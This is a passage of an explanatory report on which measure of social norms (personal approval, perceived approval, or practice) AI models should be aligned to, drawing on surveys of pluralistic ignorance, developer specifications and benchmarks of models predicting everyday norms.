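What people do can also cast doubt on what they say they approve of. If most respondents say that nobody should read work messages on Sundays, but logs show that most of them do so when no one would notice, researchers should find out whether the answers were frank or the reading is a habit people would like to break. Logs can't show which is true, or that only 30% of people approve of night-time replies when people guess that 65% do, so researchers also have to ask.

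## The case for choosing the measure by task

An employee who gets a message from her boss at 10 p.m. might ask an assistant whether the boss will be annoyed if she waits until morning. Knowing that 30% of adults in her country approve of night-time replies would be little help. If she were writing an article and asked what those adults think of such replies, that figure would be the answer. A developer could therefore have the model use whichever measure fits the request instead of picking a single alignment target. Yao and colleagues similarly advise researchers to collect either people's own views or their reports of the community's views, depending on what they want a model to match.

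### Five requests

| Request | Example | Measure that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction | "Will my host mind if I finish everything on my plate?" | Perceived approval among hosts |
| Decide what to do | "Should I answer my boss tonight?" | The user's own approval, with the other measures as information |
| Draft a message for the public | "Write a leaflet about late-night work messages." | Personal approval for what the leaflet states, perceived approval for what readers assume |
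| Simulate a poll | "How would 1,000 adults here answer this question?" | Whatever the poll asks about |
| Set a default | "Draft a reply to this." | Approval of how an assistant should behave |

A host's reaction depends largely on what she thinks guests are supposed to do. If she believes that people in her country consider it polite to leave a little food, she may take an empty plate as a request for more, or as bad manners, even if she has no strong feelings about it herself. Perceived approval among hosts is therefore the best of the four measures for predicting her reaction, especially when her relatives are at the table. If she and the guest are old friends eating alone, her own opinion probably matters more. A survey that asked hosts how they last reacted to an empty plate would be a better guide than any of the four, but it would be a different kind of measure.

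When the employee asks what she should do, the assistant cannot tell from the country's 30% approval rate whether she herself approves of late replies. Yao and colleagues suggest treating information about a community as a starting assumption that a model can revise and that should not override values the user has expressed. Before she says anything about herself, the assistant might put the chance that she approves at 30%. Once she says that she wants to keep her evenings free, the assistant learns nothing more about her values from that figure. The other measures still help her foresee what will happen if she acts on those values.

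Suppose a labor ministry is writing a leaflet to discourage managers from writing to staff at night. The ministry needs both measures. A draft that began by conceding that most people accept late replies would repeat the mistaken guess of 65%. The measure of personal approval shows that 70% of adults don't approve, and the leaflet can truthfully say so. But the writer also has to know about the 65%, because readers who believe that most people approve may not trust the 70% figure on its own, so the leaflet should explain where that figure comes from.

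A simulated poll should match the spread of answers the real poll would get, including any errors in the poll, so distribution matching is the right way to score it. If face-to-face interviews would return 60% approval in a country where only 30% privately approve, a good simulation of those interviews also returns 60%. A researcher who wants to know what people privately think shouldn't simulate that poll.

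In the last example, the employee pastes in the boss's message and writes only "Draft a reply to this." The assistant could just write the reply, or it could also suggest sending it in the morning. The developer's choice will apply to everyone who gives no guidance, whether or not they like late replies. To make that choice, the developer needs people's judgments of the assistant's conduct, like those OpenAI collected, because opinions about late replies don't settle whether an assistant should volunteer advice.

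### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a related conclusion through philosophical argument. They argue that preferences can't serve as the target for a general-purpose assistant, because a person's preferences change over time, differ between situations, and partly come from social norms, some of them oppressive. Something other than preferences has to determine which ones an AI should serve. They propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

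*Positive Alignment* (2026) restates the proposal with two examples. An AI tutor should meet the professional ethics of teaching, and an AI mediator should be fair and impartial. Suppose a pupil asks the tutor to do his homework because the whole class has theirs done that way. Even if he is right about the class, a good tutor would teach him to do it himself.

A general-purpose assistant has no established profession to borrow standards from, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is uncertain what the user wants and doesn't carry preferences from one situation to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and other people's values too. It would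 tell the employee what she may face if she answers her boss and if she doesn't, rather than infer from her nationality that she wants to answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much existing training already works this way, although developers describe it as matching human preferences. People who compare replies for training typically judge how well a reply follows instructions or how harmless it is, not how much they would enjoy it. The model learns a standard from these examples. This account is fair for paid raters who follow a developer's guidelines, but less so for projects that ask the public to rank replies by their own preference.

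On this account, the preferences people state in surveys are information about what matters, but a developer still has to decide what they are information about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Those answers are good evidence of what would please users but poor evidence of what the model should do, because they leave out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. Similarly, a lawyer preparing for trial may study a survey of jurors' attitudes, but the survey doesn't define her duty to her client.

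A good assistant should know the 30%, 65%, 80% and 45% figures, but should not treat any of them as a score to maximize. A benchmark that compared every answer with the 30% would penalize a model for correctly warning the employee that her colleagues expect a reply. A better test would check whether the model used the figure that each question called for.

The stakeholders may fail to agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can rely on norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that where a system barely affects outsiders, each party can run its own. An assistant that helps one employee word a message affects few other people, but software that scores all staff on how fast they answer at night burdens all of them, so its standard needs their agreement much more. Hypothetical agreement is the weak part of this reply, because someone has to decide what people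 would agree to, and a developer could easily conclude that they would agree to whatever the developer prefers.

### Where people want cultural alignment

Yao and colleagues also asked people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore how necessary cultural alignment is for different uses of a model. Over 80% considered it at least "somewhat necessary". Respondents saw the greatest need for it in problem solving, values and ethics, recommendations and planning, personal advice, and relationship advice. They expected their use of models for problem solving, ethical questions, emotional support and casual chat to grow, often by around 30% or more. Their reasons for avoiding models in value-laden uses included a lack of personal context, unreliability or bias, and a mismatch with their culture or values. Most thought better cultural alignment would make them more willing to use models in these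 ways.

Respondents rated cultural alignment as more necessary for some uses than for others, which gives some support to choosing the measure by task. But the ratings don't show which measure people would want for each use. Someone who wants culturally aligned relationship advice might want to know what her family expects, or might want advice that reflects her own values. The complaint about personal context suggests that any national figure would leave some users dissatisfied. "Somewhat necessary" is also a low threshold, and the results combine all four countries. The questions appear in the same list as Yao and colleagues' screening questions, so the respondents had probably signed up for paid work on language models and may care about the subject more than most people.

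### What developers have written down

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. One of the five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms, and guidance on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

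The word "relevant" fits choosing the measure by situation, but "social norms" doesn't specify which measure a model should use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A case of pluralistic ignorance would be more instructive.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) uses similarly broad language about individual countries, listing respect for local laws and "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the things that make AI locally relevant. A developer can look up a law, but has to choose how to measure a norm. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to being open about significant changes to a model's behavior, including those due to local laws. If a developer adapts a model to local norms, the same openness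 would require it to disclose which measure it used.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, relies more on judgment than on strict rules. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when the request is truly ambiguous. Operators, the businesses and individuals that build products on Claude, can adjust its defaults within Anthropic's policies, and users can adjust them further within the operator's limits. A travel company could therefore have Claude follow the etiquette of the country a customer is visiting, but it would still have to decide whether that means the etiquette residents approve of or the etiquette they think others demand.

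Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### Sorting requests and answering mixed ones

Choosing a measure by task requires classifying each request first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that users could select a mode, or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) could specify the context. Otherwise the model has to infer it. The inference doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose 60% of questions about late messages ask how others will react and 40% ask what people privately think. An assistant that always uses perceived approval picks the right measure 60% of the time. One that classifies each question first does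 better if it is right more than 60% of the time. But some mistakes are worse than others. An assistant that gives the 65% figure to someone who asked what people privately think spreads a false belief.

Whoever classifies requests also gains some power over the answers. An employer that provides an assistant to its staff could instruct it to treat every question about late messages as a question about what managers expect, even when staff are asking what is right. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow unusual instructions from operators if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them and little potential for harm, and this instruction might well qualify.

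Many requests fit more than one type. An employee who asks "Should I answer my boss tonight?" is asking both what others expect and what is right, and may not have separated the two. A defender of choosing by task can reply that the assistant doesn't have to choose between the measures, because it can state each separately. For example, it could say, "Your colleagues may expect a reply. But most adults here say privately that staff shouldn't have to answer at night, and fewer than half of staff answer then." This way, the assistant predicts what her colleagues expect without endorsing it, and leaves the decision to her.

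The answer is short because the example supplies every figure. In practice, the assistant would also have to explain whom each survey covered and how old it is, and a user who wanted a yes or no might stop reading. An assistant that handles the employee's email can't give a separate answer for each measure. It has to either send a reply at 10 p.m. or wait, unless it interrupts her evening to ask.

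Missing data are a bigger problem. Asking the 19 "justifiable" items in the World Values Survey in 60 countries would yield 1,140 national figures on personal approval. Covering the other three measures would take another 3,420, and distinguishing bosses from colleagues or cities from villages would take more still. For most norms, a developer has at best a figure for personal approval. An assistant could honestly say that it doesn't know what people expect of one another, but that would be little help to someone about to visit a host. If it gives its own estimate instead, it should say so.

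Stating the measures separately doesn't remove the need for a default either. The developer still has to decide whether the assistant should volunteer all this to someone who only asked for a draft, and people may well disagree about that. The standards for a good assistant are norms too, so the developer again has to choose between what people approve of in an assistant and what they think others expect of one. The case for personal approval is stronger here than with late replies, because the aim is to find rules that the people affected can accept for themselves. But developers can't take those rules from surveys about human conduct, because Niszczota and Antoniou found that people apply somewhat different norms to AI.

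## How far approval, perception and practice differ

Researchers have compared two or more of the four measures on subjects such as student drinking, women's work and climate change. They usually find a gap, but its size and even its direction depend on the subject, the country and whom people are guessing about. If people judged one another correctly and acted on their own views, all four measures would agree, and a developer could use whichever cost least to collect.

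### Student drinking

In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies conducted at Princeton University that became a standard example of pluralistic ignorance. Most older students there belonged to eating clubs that served free alcohol three nights a week (Wardwell, *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*, 1999). In the first study, students rated how comfortable they were with Princeton students' drinking habits, and how comfortable the average undergraduate was. They rated the average student as much more comfortable than themselves, although the two sets of ratings would have had the same average if everyone had guessed correctly.

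Students also thought that other students' comfort varied less than it did. This second error matters for distribution matching because a developer matching perceived approval would need to know how much disagreement people think there is, as well as where they think the average lies.

The second study tested whether the gap came from the order of the questions or from students finding "the average undergraduate" too vague to picture. Half the students answered about others before themselves, and the question was about their friends instead of the average undergraduate. The gap remained. The third study followed second-year students for about eight weeks. The men's own attitudes moved toward the norm they wrongly perceived, while the women's did not. Personal approval and perceived approval are therefore not independent. A survey of those men in December would have recorded opinions that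 their misperception in September had helped to form.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked new Princeton students nearly the same two questions, on a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable). The 143 students who completed the study rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. Four to six months later, after they had all taken part in discussions about alcohol, the figures were 7.06 and 7.31. The gaps are small, and all four averages are above the midpoint of 6, so the typical student in this group was fairly comfortable with campus drinking and thought that others were more so.

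Comfort isn't quite the same as approval, because someone can dislike looking after a drunk roommate without thinking that students shouldn't drink. An earlier study by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice describe, came closer to measuring approval. Students read five statements about drinking and picked one for their own attitude and one for the general campus attitude. Almost two-thirds personally chose the moderate statement that an occasional "drunk" is okay if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of them for the campus.

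Students also misjudge how much their peers drink. At Northern Illinois University in 1988, 45% of students had five or more drinks when they partied, but the average student guessed 69%, according to The Dartmouth's *An accidental creation, social norms grows in influence* (2002). *Drinking Over the Lifespan*, a review of research on young adults, concludes that students invariably overestimate their peers' drinking when researchers can check the guesses against objective evidence.

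But students seem to judge people they know well more accurately. In a 2017 study of 108 students, summarized in *Using social network analysis to examine alcohol use among adults*, participants were right about how much the friends they named drank but overestimated the drinking of other people in their residence hall. This is consistent with the Princeton result about friends, because students can see how much a friend drinks but not how comfortable the friend is with it.

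Most of this research measures actual practice by what students say about their own drinking. Miller and Cathy McFarland instead ran an experiment that observed behavior directly. As Wardwell recounts, each participant sat alone with an almost incomprehensible article and could go and ask the experimenter for help. On average, participants guessed that 37% of the others would ask, but none did.

### Women's work and hiring in 60 countries

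The drinking studies mostly cover American students. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023, revised January 2026) covers 60 countries and compares what people approve of with what they think others approve of. Gallup interviewed 66,214 people for the study between September 2020 and February 2021, typically about 1,000 per country. The samples represent each country's residents aged 15 and over. Gallup conducted the interviews by telephone, except in India and Pakistan, where it conducted them in person.

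Each respondent gave an opinion on one of two statements, which the researchers assigned at random:

- Women should have the freedom to work outside of the home.
- The government and companies should give priority to women when hiring for leadership positions.

Interviewers then asked how many of 100 random people in the country would agree if asked the same question. Respondents guessed separately for 100 men and 100 women, in random order. The gap is the average guess minus the share who actually agreed.

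In every country, majorities of both men and women supported women's freedom to work, and people underestimated that support. Countries differed much more on the second statement, about affirmative action, which most respondents opposed in 15 countries. The table gives some of the results, with the average guess calculated from the other two figures.

| Statement and place | Agree | Average guess | Gap |
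|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to work, 60-country average | 91.3% | 70.7% | −20.6 |
| Freedom to work, Indonesia | 66.0% | 58.8% | −7.2 |
| Affirmative action, 60-country average | 66.6% | 57.6% | −9.0 |
| Affirmative action, India | 93.5% | 63.3% | −30.2 |
| Affirmative action, Czech Republic | 28.4% | 46.5% | +18.1 |

Respondents in Tanzania underestimated support for women's freedom to work the most, by 32.6 points. The gaps were smallest in Egypt and Indonesia. Part of the underestimation occurs because support is so high. When 99.8% of Dutch respondents agree, nobody can guess much too high, so any large error lowers the average guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because people underestimated men's support by 28.6 points on average and women's by only 13.1, even though men's lower support (88.2% against 94.4%) left more room for high guesses. In Brazil, guesses about men were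 46.3 points too low.

People in less gender-equal countries tended to underestimate support for affirmative action, while people in more gender-equal countries tended to overestimate it. The researchers measured equality with a United Nations index that includes the labor market and political empowerment. Overestimates were largest in Poland (20.1 points) and the Czech Republic. In the most gender-equal countries, people estimated men's support almost correctly but greatly overestimated women's. Polish respondents overestimated women's support by 33.2 points.

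These gaps matter in two ways for a developer who builds national targets. First, people's guesses about others' opinions vary less between countries than the opinions themselves. India and the Czech Republic are 65 points apart in actual support for affirmative action but only 17 points apart in perceived support, so a model that matched perceived approval would have much less cultural difference to reproduce. Second, a large gap doesn't always change the majority answer. The 60-country averages for women's freedom to work, 91.3% and 70.7%, are both majorities in favor, so a developer who kept only the majority answer would get the same target from either.

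### Whether people answered honestly

Social desirability bias could also produce a gap, if respondents overstate their own support. Bursztyn and colleagues made several checks for it.

They had 1,006 Americans answer the affirmative action question online, either directly or by a randomized response method like the secret coin toss. Support was 35% with the direct question and 32% with the randomized method, a difference that chance could easily explain. For freedom to work, they rely on an experiment in Saudi Arabia that also let people hide their individual answers. In the 54 countries where they could compare answers given to male and female interviewers, the interviewer's gender rarely made a significant difference. They also found that in most countries, people who reported more good deeds, such as helping a stranger or giving to charity, didn't support the policies more. This check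 is weak, because people who report good deeds may really have done them.

In the last check, part of the 60-country survey, some respondents guessed how many people "will say that they agree", and others guessed how many "will truly agree". The guesses were nearly the same. Bursztyn and colleagues reason that people who misstate their own views would expect others to do so too. That is plausible, but it may fail where pluralistic ignorance is strongest, because someone who hides an unpopular opinion but believes everyone else is sincere would give the same answer to both questions.

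Together, the checks make it unlikely that dishonest answers account for the overall result. About one respondent in five would have to be feigning support to remove the average gap on freedom to work. Dishonest answers could still explain the gap in a single country such as Egypt, where it is 7.4 points and modest exaggeration would be enough. The American experiment can't show whether that happened there.

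### Why people misjudge one another

Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to two tendencies. The first is minority overweighting, in which people overestimate how common the minority view is. Almost 80% of respondents did this on freedom to work, and about 70% on affirmative action. The second is gender stereotyping, in which people exaggerate the difference between men's and women's views. About 65% did this on each question. False consensus was also widespread but affected national averages less. The researchers also looked for wishful thinking, for example by checking whether women with jobs were more likely than other women to think that people approved of women working, but found no consistent pattern.

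The basic version of their model describes one person's guess about a whole country:

guess = S + γv + λ(50 − S) + u

S is the actual percentage of people who support the policy. The number v is 1 if the person making the guess supports it and −1 if not, so γ measures false consensus in percentage points. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures minority overweighting, which pulls the guess toward 50. The term u covers everything else that affects the guess.

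Take the average support for women's freedom to work, S = 91.3, and suppose that γ is 5 and λ is 0.41. These values are illustrative, but they fit the observed relationship across countries, in which each extra point of actual support raised the average guess by 0.69 points. Ignoring u, a supporter guesses

91.3 + 5 − 0.41 × 41.3 = 79.4

and an opponent guesses 10 points less, or 69.4. Since supporters are 91.3% of the population, the average guess is 78.5. The real average was 70.7, so the basic model leaves about 8 points unexplained.

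Repeating the calculation for each gender shows where those points come from. The model predicts an average guess of about 80 for women's support, and the real guess was 81. For men's support it predicts 77, but the real guess was only 60. Respondents therefore thought much worse of men than minority overweighting alone would imply. In the fuller version of the model, Bursztyn and colleagues add terms for the real difference between men and women and for general beliefs about each gender. Across countries, the perceived difference in support for women's work was roughly

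18.15 + 0.57 × actual difference

This gives 21.7 when the actual difference is 6.2 points, and still gives 18 when there is no difference. So people seem to apply a general idea about men, whatever men in their own country think.

The pull toward 50 also explains why the error on affirmative action changes direction. Across countries, the average guess was about 41 percentage points plus a quarter of actual support. That formula gives the correct answer when actual support is about 55%, so people underestimate support where it is higher and overestimate it where it is lower. Support tends to be low in the most gender-equal countries, so people there can overestimate it without being worse at guessing than people elsewhere or making a different kind of mistake.

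*A century of pluralistic ignorance* argues that false consensus can't produce collective errors because individual mistakes cancel out. In this model, they cancel out only if opinion is evenly divided. When 91.3% of people are on one side, false consensus raises the average guess of that share by about 4 points, while minority overweighting lowers it by about 17.

The researchers estimated the fuller model on 30 randomly chosen countries and found that it predicted the overall pattern in the other 30. This is good evidence that the pattern is general. But "minority overweighting" describes the error more than it explains it, and several causes could be at work:

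- Opinion may have changed faster than people realize.
- News reports that give both sides equal time can make a small minority look large.
- People with minority views may campaign harder, and politicians may take positions that most of the public doesn't share.
- People who aren't sure may give an answer near the middle.

All of these explanations predict that people will underestimate support for women's freedom to work, so the survey results can't distinguish between them. The survey also has no earlier wave that could be used to test the first explanation. That explanation would fit the Czech overestimate of support for affirmative action only if support used to be higher.

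Other studies help explain the third cause. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes research at Vassar College, a campus with a liberal reputation, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal. In prisons, the guards and inmates with the harshest attitudes toward the other group tended to act as spokespeople, and each group overestimated how hardline its own members were. Guesses about a group can therefore err in either political direction, depending on which members are most visible.

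It can also push the average guess past 50%. In the night-messages country, 30% approve and the average guess is 65%. If people were simply unsure, the average should be between 30% and 50%, so 65% suggests that they are learning from something misleading, such as a few managers who loudly praise late replies. A developer who found such a gap would have more reason to ask whose opinions people are hearing than if the guesses had only moved toward 50%.

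Bursztyn and colleagues warn that errors in measuring beliefs could exaggerate how close people's estimates of others' views are to 50%. They therefore regard as suggestive their evidence that the tendency to overestimate how common minority views are has a larger effect than false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view.

### Which measure goes with behavior

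The same survey offers some evidence about whether approval or perception better predicts behavior. Women who supported women's freedom to work were 9.5 percentage points more likely to work for an employer than women who opposed it. Men's views on the subject had no such link with their own employment. Women who thought others were supportive were also more likely to have such a job. Based on the researchers' estimates, a woman who guessed that 90% of others were supportive was about 2.6 points more likely to have one than a woman who guessed 70%.

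Both links weakened but didn't disappear when Bursztyn and colleagues considered the two beliefs together and adjusted for age, marital status and education. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a job may introduce a woman to colleagues who approve of her working.

To study affirmative action, the researchers ran a separate online experiment with 1,995 Americans. Participants could sign a real petition for or against giving women priority, and could donate part of a possible bonus to an organization on either side. They also said whether they would hire a woman over an equally qualified man, and whether they would share supportive posts on social media. Personal approval strongly predicted all four choices, but the role of perceived approval varied. Among men with the same personal view, those who guessed 20 points higher for public support were more likely to choose the pro-women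 option by the following amounts.

| Choice | Difference for a guess 20 points higher |
|---|---|
| Share a supportive post (hypothetical) | 8.6 points |
| Sign the petition | 6.0 points |
| Donate | 4.6 points |
| Hire the woman (hypothetical) | −0.7 points (not statistically significant) |

The strongest link is with the most public act, which fits Chiu and colleagues' argument that perceived norms guide people mainly when others are watching. The hiring question, which participants answered alone, also fits this argument, but the donation fits less well. Two of the four choices were hypothetical, and someone who says she would share a post may never do so.

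### Willingness to pay for climate action

On climate change, the gap between people's own willingness to act and what they believe about others is often large enough that a majority looks like a minority. Andre and colleagues surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries through the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, as described in Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*. They asked respondents whether they would be willing to give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in their country would be. Worldwide, 69% said they were willing, but on average respondents guessed that only 43% of others were.

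People in all 125 countries underestimated how willing others were to contribute. According to ICT's *89 percent*, respondents in almost every country thought only a minority would contribute, although a majority was willing in all but a few. The gap between actual and perceived willingness was as much as 40 percentage points in some countries, including Greece and Gabon.

The 26-point gap is between the share of people who say they would be willing to pay and the share of others they think would, so it measures neither approval of a norm nor actual payment. The survey did ask about approval, and 86% said that people in their country should try to fight global warming. But respondents didn't guess how many others would say so, which means the survey can't show how far perceived approval differs from actual approval.

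No one checked whether the 69% would pay, either. In a separate American sample, people who said they were willing gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who weren't. Their answers were therefore related to what they gave, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of the world would give 1% of their income each month. If many of the 69% wouldn't, the pessimistic guess of 43% might be closer to the share who would really pay, though it would still be wrong about how many say they would.

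People who were willing to contribute also tended to think that others were. For each additional percentage point in a respondent's guess of how many others were willing, the chance that the respondent was willing rose by 0.46 points. The climate researchers interpret this as conditional cooperation, meaning that people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to. Bursztyn and colleagues treat a similar correlation in their own data as false consensus, meaning that people assume others share their views, though they acknowledge that people may also adopt a view because they think it is common. A single survey can't show whether one or both interpretations are right.

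### What GLOBE's managers said is and should be

The Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness project, or GLOBE, compared perception with approval long before these surveys. Its researchers asked roughly 17,000 managers in 62 societies to describe their society as it is and as it should be. The questions cover nine dimensions, such as assertiveness, power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance (how far they rely on rules and routines to avoid uncertainty).

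In this report's terms, the "should be" answers are closest to personal approval, and the "as is" answers are mostly perceived practice. But one "as is" question is about whether people in the society expect followers to obey their leaders without question, which is closer to perceived approval.

On seven of the nine dimensions, practice and values were negatively correlated, meaning that societies that practiced something more tended to value it less. For example, managers in country A might rate their society's reliance on rules at 3 out of 7 and say it should be 5, while managers in country B rate theirs at 5 and say it should be 4. B is then the more rule-bound culture if judged by what managers see, but A is if judged by what they want. In the surveys on gender and climate, by contrast, countries with higher actual support also tended to have higher guesses of that support, so the two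 measures at least ranked countries similarly.

Researchers disagree about the reason. The economists Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn point to diminishing marginal utility, the principle that the more people have of something, the less they want an additional amount. Managers in an orderly country may value order greatly but see little need for more, while those in a chaotic country want a lot more. On this view, "should be" answers measure how much people want a change rather than how much they value the thing itself.

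The principle is familiar, but it produces a negative correlation only with a further assumption. If managers in A and B both had an ideal of 5 and answered with it, their "should be" scores would be equal. For A to score higher, managers must take the question to be about how urgently their society should change.

Vas Taras and colleagues trace at least part of the pattern to the questionnaire. Respondents may use their description of society as an anchor when they say what it should be like. A manager who has just rated reliance on rules at 2 might choose 6 to signal that there should be much more, without having a precise level in mind. To help separate this explanation from the first, researchers could ask half the managers only the "should be" questions. If anchoring is responsible, the negative correlation should shrink in that half.

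Hofstede, whose questionnaire is the main rival to GLOBE's, made a broader criticism. He distinguished the desirable, which is what people think should hold for everyone, from the desired, which is what they want for themselves, and argued that GLOBE's abstract questions about society measure the desirable. He also doubted that managers could describe their own society reliably, since many have little to compare it with. If he is right, the "as is" scores aren't a good measure of practice, and the "should be" scores don't show what managers want for themselves.

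None of these explanations rules out the others, and the dispute affects how a developer can use the data. If the "should be" answers express a wish for change, a model trained on them could misrepresent what people approve of. For example, a society that already has the order it wants would appear to care little about order.

In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned the framework into a benchmark for AI models. They compared four models from the United States (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) with four from China (two versions of Ernie, GLM-4 and Qwen-14b), all now several generations old. They gave the models closed questions and open-ended writing tasks, and had a panel of language models score the writing. They concluded that open-ended tasks are the more promising way to evaluate cultural values.

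Their introduction presents the nine dimensions as a way to measure a model's "cultural values" without distinguishing the two forms of question. The definitions they reproduce from GLOBE don't separate approval from practice either. Power distance is how far members of a society "expect and agree" that power should be concentrated, which combines a belief about what will happen with approval of it. Assertiveness is how assertive people are, which describes conduct.

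When a model is compared with human data, the form of the question can change which country the model appears to match. In the invented example, a model that scored 5 on reliance on rules would exactly match country A on the "should be" form and country B on the "as is" form, so a researcher could call it aligned with either country. Comparing the model's "should be" answers with the managers' "as is" answers would be even worse, because the score would mix any difference between the model and the managers with the difference between the managers' two sets of answers.

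### Small gaps and missing records

The measures agree fairly well in some cases. Students were right about how much their close friends drank. Indonesians' average guess about support for women's freedom to work was only 7.2 points too low, and people in the most gender-equal countries estimated men's support for affirmative action almost correctly. In such cases a developer could use either measure without changing the target much.

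But a small average gap can hide large errors. Across the 60 countries, people underestimated women's support for affirmative action by less than one point on average, because overestimates in countries such as Poland offset underestimates elsewhere. A developer who plans to use perceived approval for one country, or one group within it, needs the figures for that country or group.

Researchers have data on actual practice less often than on the other measures. In the 60-country survey, they know which respondents have jobs, but they didn't ask people to guess how many women work. They also didn't count how many employers give women priority for leadership positions. The climate survey has no record of payments. GLOBE has only managers' descriptions of their societies, and most of the drinking research relies on students' self-reports. The night-messages example assumes that all four measures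 exist for the same act in the same population, but researchers didn't collect all four for any of these subjects.

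## Whether models can reproduce the measure they are aimed at

A developer can choose an alignment target carefully and still get a model that misses it or matches a different one. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, which comes from a single country. The researchers combined 37 behaviors, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025, the researchers had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, estimate the average rating for each scenario.

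GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages. The model came closer to the averages than all 555 participants did with their own ratings. Participants could give only whole numbers, but the model still came closer than 553 of them when its estimates were rounded. Newer models did almost as well that August. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%.

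This comparison favors the models, because only they were predicting the average. Suppose five people rate singing on a bus 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 4.4. A model that guesses 5 comes closer than four of the five, but those four haven't made a mistake if they were giving their own opinions. The study shows that models can predict average American ratings very well. Showing that models predict American norms better than Americans do would require asking people to guess the average too.

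Some of the errors were large. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but the actual average was 7.72. For reading in church, it predicted 2.73, and the actual average was 6.43. The models' errors were also correlated, so averaging several models wouldn't remove them.

### What the ratings measure

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are reporting their perception of a shared norm more than their own preference. If so, all the participants were estimating the same standard, and those far from the average had misjudged it. The ratings would then measure perceived approval.

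The question didn't mention other people's views, however, so the ratings are better classed as personal approval. The word "appropriate" probably leads people to think about shared rules more than "Do you approve?" would. Someone who sees nothing wrong with belching on a date may still rate it as inappropriate because she knows others would disapprove. But Krupka and Weber, who use the same word, also pay respondents for matching one another's answers, which would be unnecessary if the word alone made people report the norm. Strimling and colleagues cite a study by Zou and colleagues in support, but the Poles and Americans in that study gave different answers about what they considered good and what they thought others considered good, so people can evidently distinguish the two.

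Asking the model to predict other people's ratings doesn't change the target, since the correct answer is still the average of what respondents themselves think. Personal and perceived approval are probably close for singing on a bus, but they may differ for answering the boss at 10 p.m., so success on the first kind of question is weak evidence of success on the second. The ratings also don't measure how often people sing on a bus.

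Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, offers a way to test whether answers reflect one shared standard. It treats respondents as informants who each know part of a common answer key that the researcher doesn't have. In the simplest version, for yes/no questions, informant i knows the answer to a share Dᵢ of the questions and guesses the rest with an even chance of being right. The share of questions on which informants i and j agree is then

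agreement = (1 + DᵢDⱼ) / 2

This lets researchers work out how much each informant knows without the answer key. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Carla on 70%, and Ben and Carla on 65%. Multiplying the shares of answers each pair knows then gives 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so Ana must know 80% of the answers, Ben 60% and Carla 50%. The researchers then reconstruct the key, giving Ana's answers the most weight. If agreement among a larger group doesn't fit this pattern, the group probably doesn't share a single standard.

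A researcher could add a model as another informant and estimate its knowledge in the same way. This would be fairer than measuring everyone's distance from the average, provided that people and the model answer the same question. Adding several models would be risky, because the method assumes that informants make mistakes independently. If the models' errors were correlated, they would agree on wrong answers and the method would overestimate their knowledge.

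Like Krupka and Weber's procedure, the method can confirm a shared misperception. If researchers asked people in the night-messages country whether most adults there approve of late replies, the answer in the reconstructed key would probably be "yes".

### Differences between societies

Cultural alignment requires a model to know how societies differ, and a study of one country can't test that knowledge. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models against the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In that 2023–2024 survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviors in 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The models estimated the average rating that people in each society would give each of the 150 combinations of behavior and situation.

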